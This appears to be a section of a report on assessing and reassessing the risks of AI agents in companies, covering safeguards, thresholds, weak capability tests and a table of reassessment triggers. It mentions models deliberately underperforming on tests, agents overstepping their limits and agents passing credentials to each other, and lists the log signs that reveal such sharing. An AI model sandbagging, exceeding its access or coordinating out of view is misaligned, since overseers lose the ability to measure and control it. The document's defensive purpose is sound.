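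Some safeguards hardly reduce the work an agent can do. A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion, like Railway's, lets an agent do its job and gives people time to reverse a mistake. A company should try such safeguards before it removes access that its agents use every day. But to prevent harms that nobody can reverse, such as the theft of a model's weights, it may have to remove that access and accept that its agents will get less done.

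Koessler and colleagues describe setting a threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. A stricter threshold lets fewer dangerous deployments through but blocks a larger number of useful ones. The right balance depends on the harm, so a company could reasonably set a looser threshold for an agent that might cause an hour's outage than for one that might destroy every copy of its records.

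### How assessments go wrong

An assessment can become outdated when somebody gives the agent more access. The clearest sign of this is a log entry showing the agent using a credential or system that isn't in the agent's description. A company should also test the important limits in a copy of the system, in case the description was wrong from the start.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. When AISI measured how quickly cyber abilities are growing, it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the measure. The limited results show a trend, but a company that used them to clear a model would underestimate the model's abilities.

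If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test was probably too short. The test may also have underestimated the model if it gave up early, refused part of the task, or failed at something it does in daily use. Models may also deliberately underperform. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic checked for this in a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview.

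Too few runs can have the same effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses five runs per model on The Last Ones, which is enough to study the effect of a larger budget. But a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of about 52%.

A model can change while keeping the same name. A newer version of Mythos Preview, for example, did better on both of AISI's ranges, and AISI warned that large jumps in ability do not always require a new release. A company should record the exact version it tested and check that the same version is running. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the company's threshold also needs a margin for the next version.

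Agents may also share what they learn, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, and a test of one agent would miss the effect of this sharing. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of finding a certain password. If they work separately, one agent will have it on average. If they share it, there is a 64% chance that all 20 will have it, which raises the average to about 13.

Signs of sharing include an agent using a password it was never given and did not find itself, notes addressed to other agents, and several agents suddenly trying the same unusual approach. Sharing can also help an attacker. Gekker and colleagues point out that someone who takes over one agent may be able to influence the agents it works with.

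### When to assess again

Delaney and colleagues propose that AI companies update their safety case when the means, motive or opportunity for harm increases, or after a serious and unexpected incident. If only part of the case's argument has failed, the company can update just that part. A similar rule would suit any business that uses agents, provided the events it lists are specific enough for staff to recognise.

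| Event | What to assess again |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a credential, tool or permission, or somebody finds one that the description omits | What the agent can now reach, and whether its threshold still applies |
| More people can instruct the agent, or fewer people have to approve its actions | Whether an outsider could direct it, and whether approvals still stop dangerous requests |
| The supplier changes the model, or the company gives it more time, computing power or better tools | The model's capability, with the new version and budget |
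| Agents gain a shared memory or a way to exchange messages, or their number rises sharply | What the agents can do as a group |
| The company moves a backup, shortens a deletion delay or stops reading a log | The capability needed to cause the harm |
| An agent oversteps its limits, even without doing damage | The agent's access, the tests that missed the problem, and other agents in similar positions |
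| Researchers show that a model of similar ability can defeat the same kind of barrier | Whether the barrier still counts, with a test of the company's own set-up |
| Three months pass without any of these events | The whole description, in case small changes have added up |

At the current pace, three months is a reasonable maximum time between reviews. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next models improved faster than that. Even at that rate, models could complete tasks about 1.6 times as long after three months and almost six times as long after a year. An annual review would therefore be far too slow for a company that regularly moves to the newest model.

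Delaney and colleagues would allow 14 days for an update, which is too long for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds. If the company plans a change, it should finish the assessment before the change takes effect. If it discovers unrecorded access, it should remove that access and then decide whether the agent needs it.
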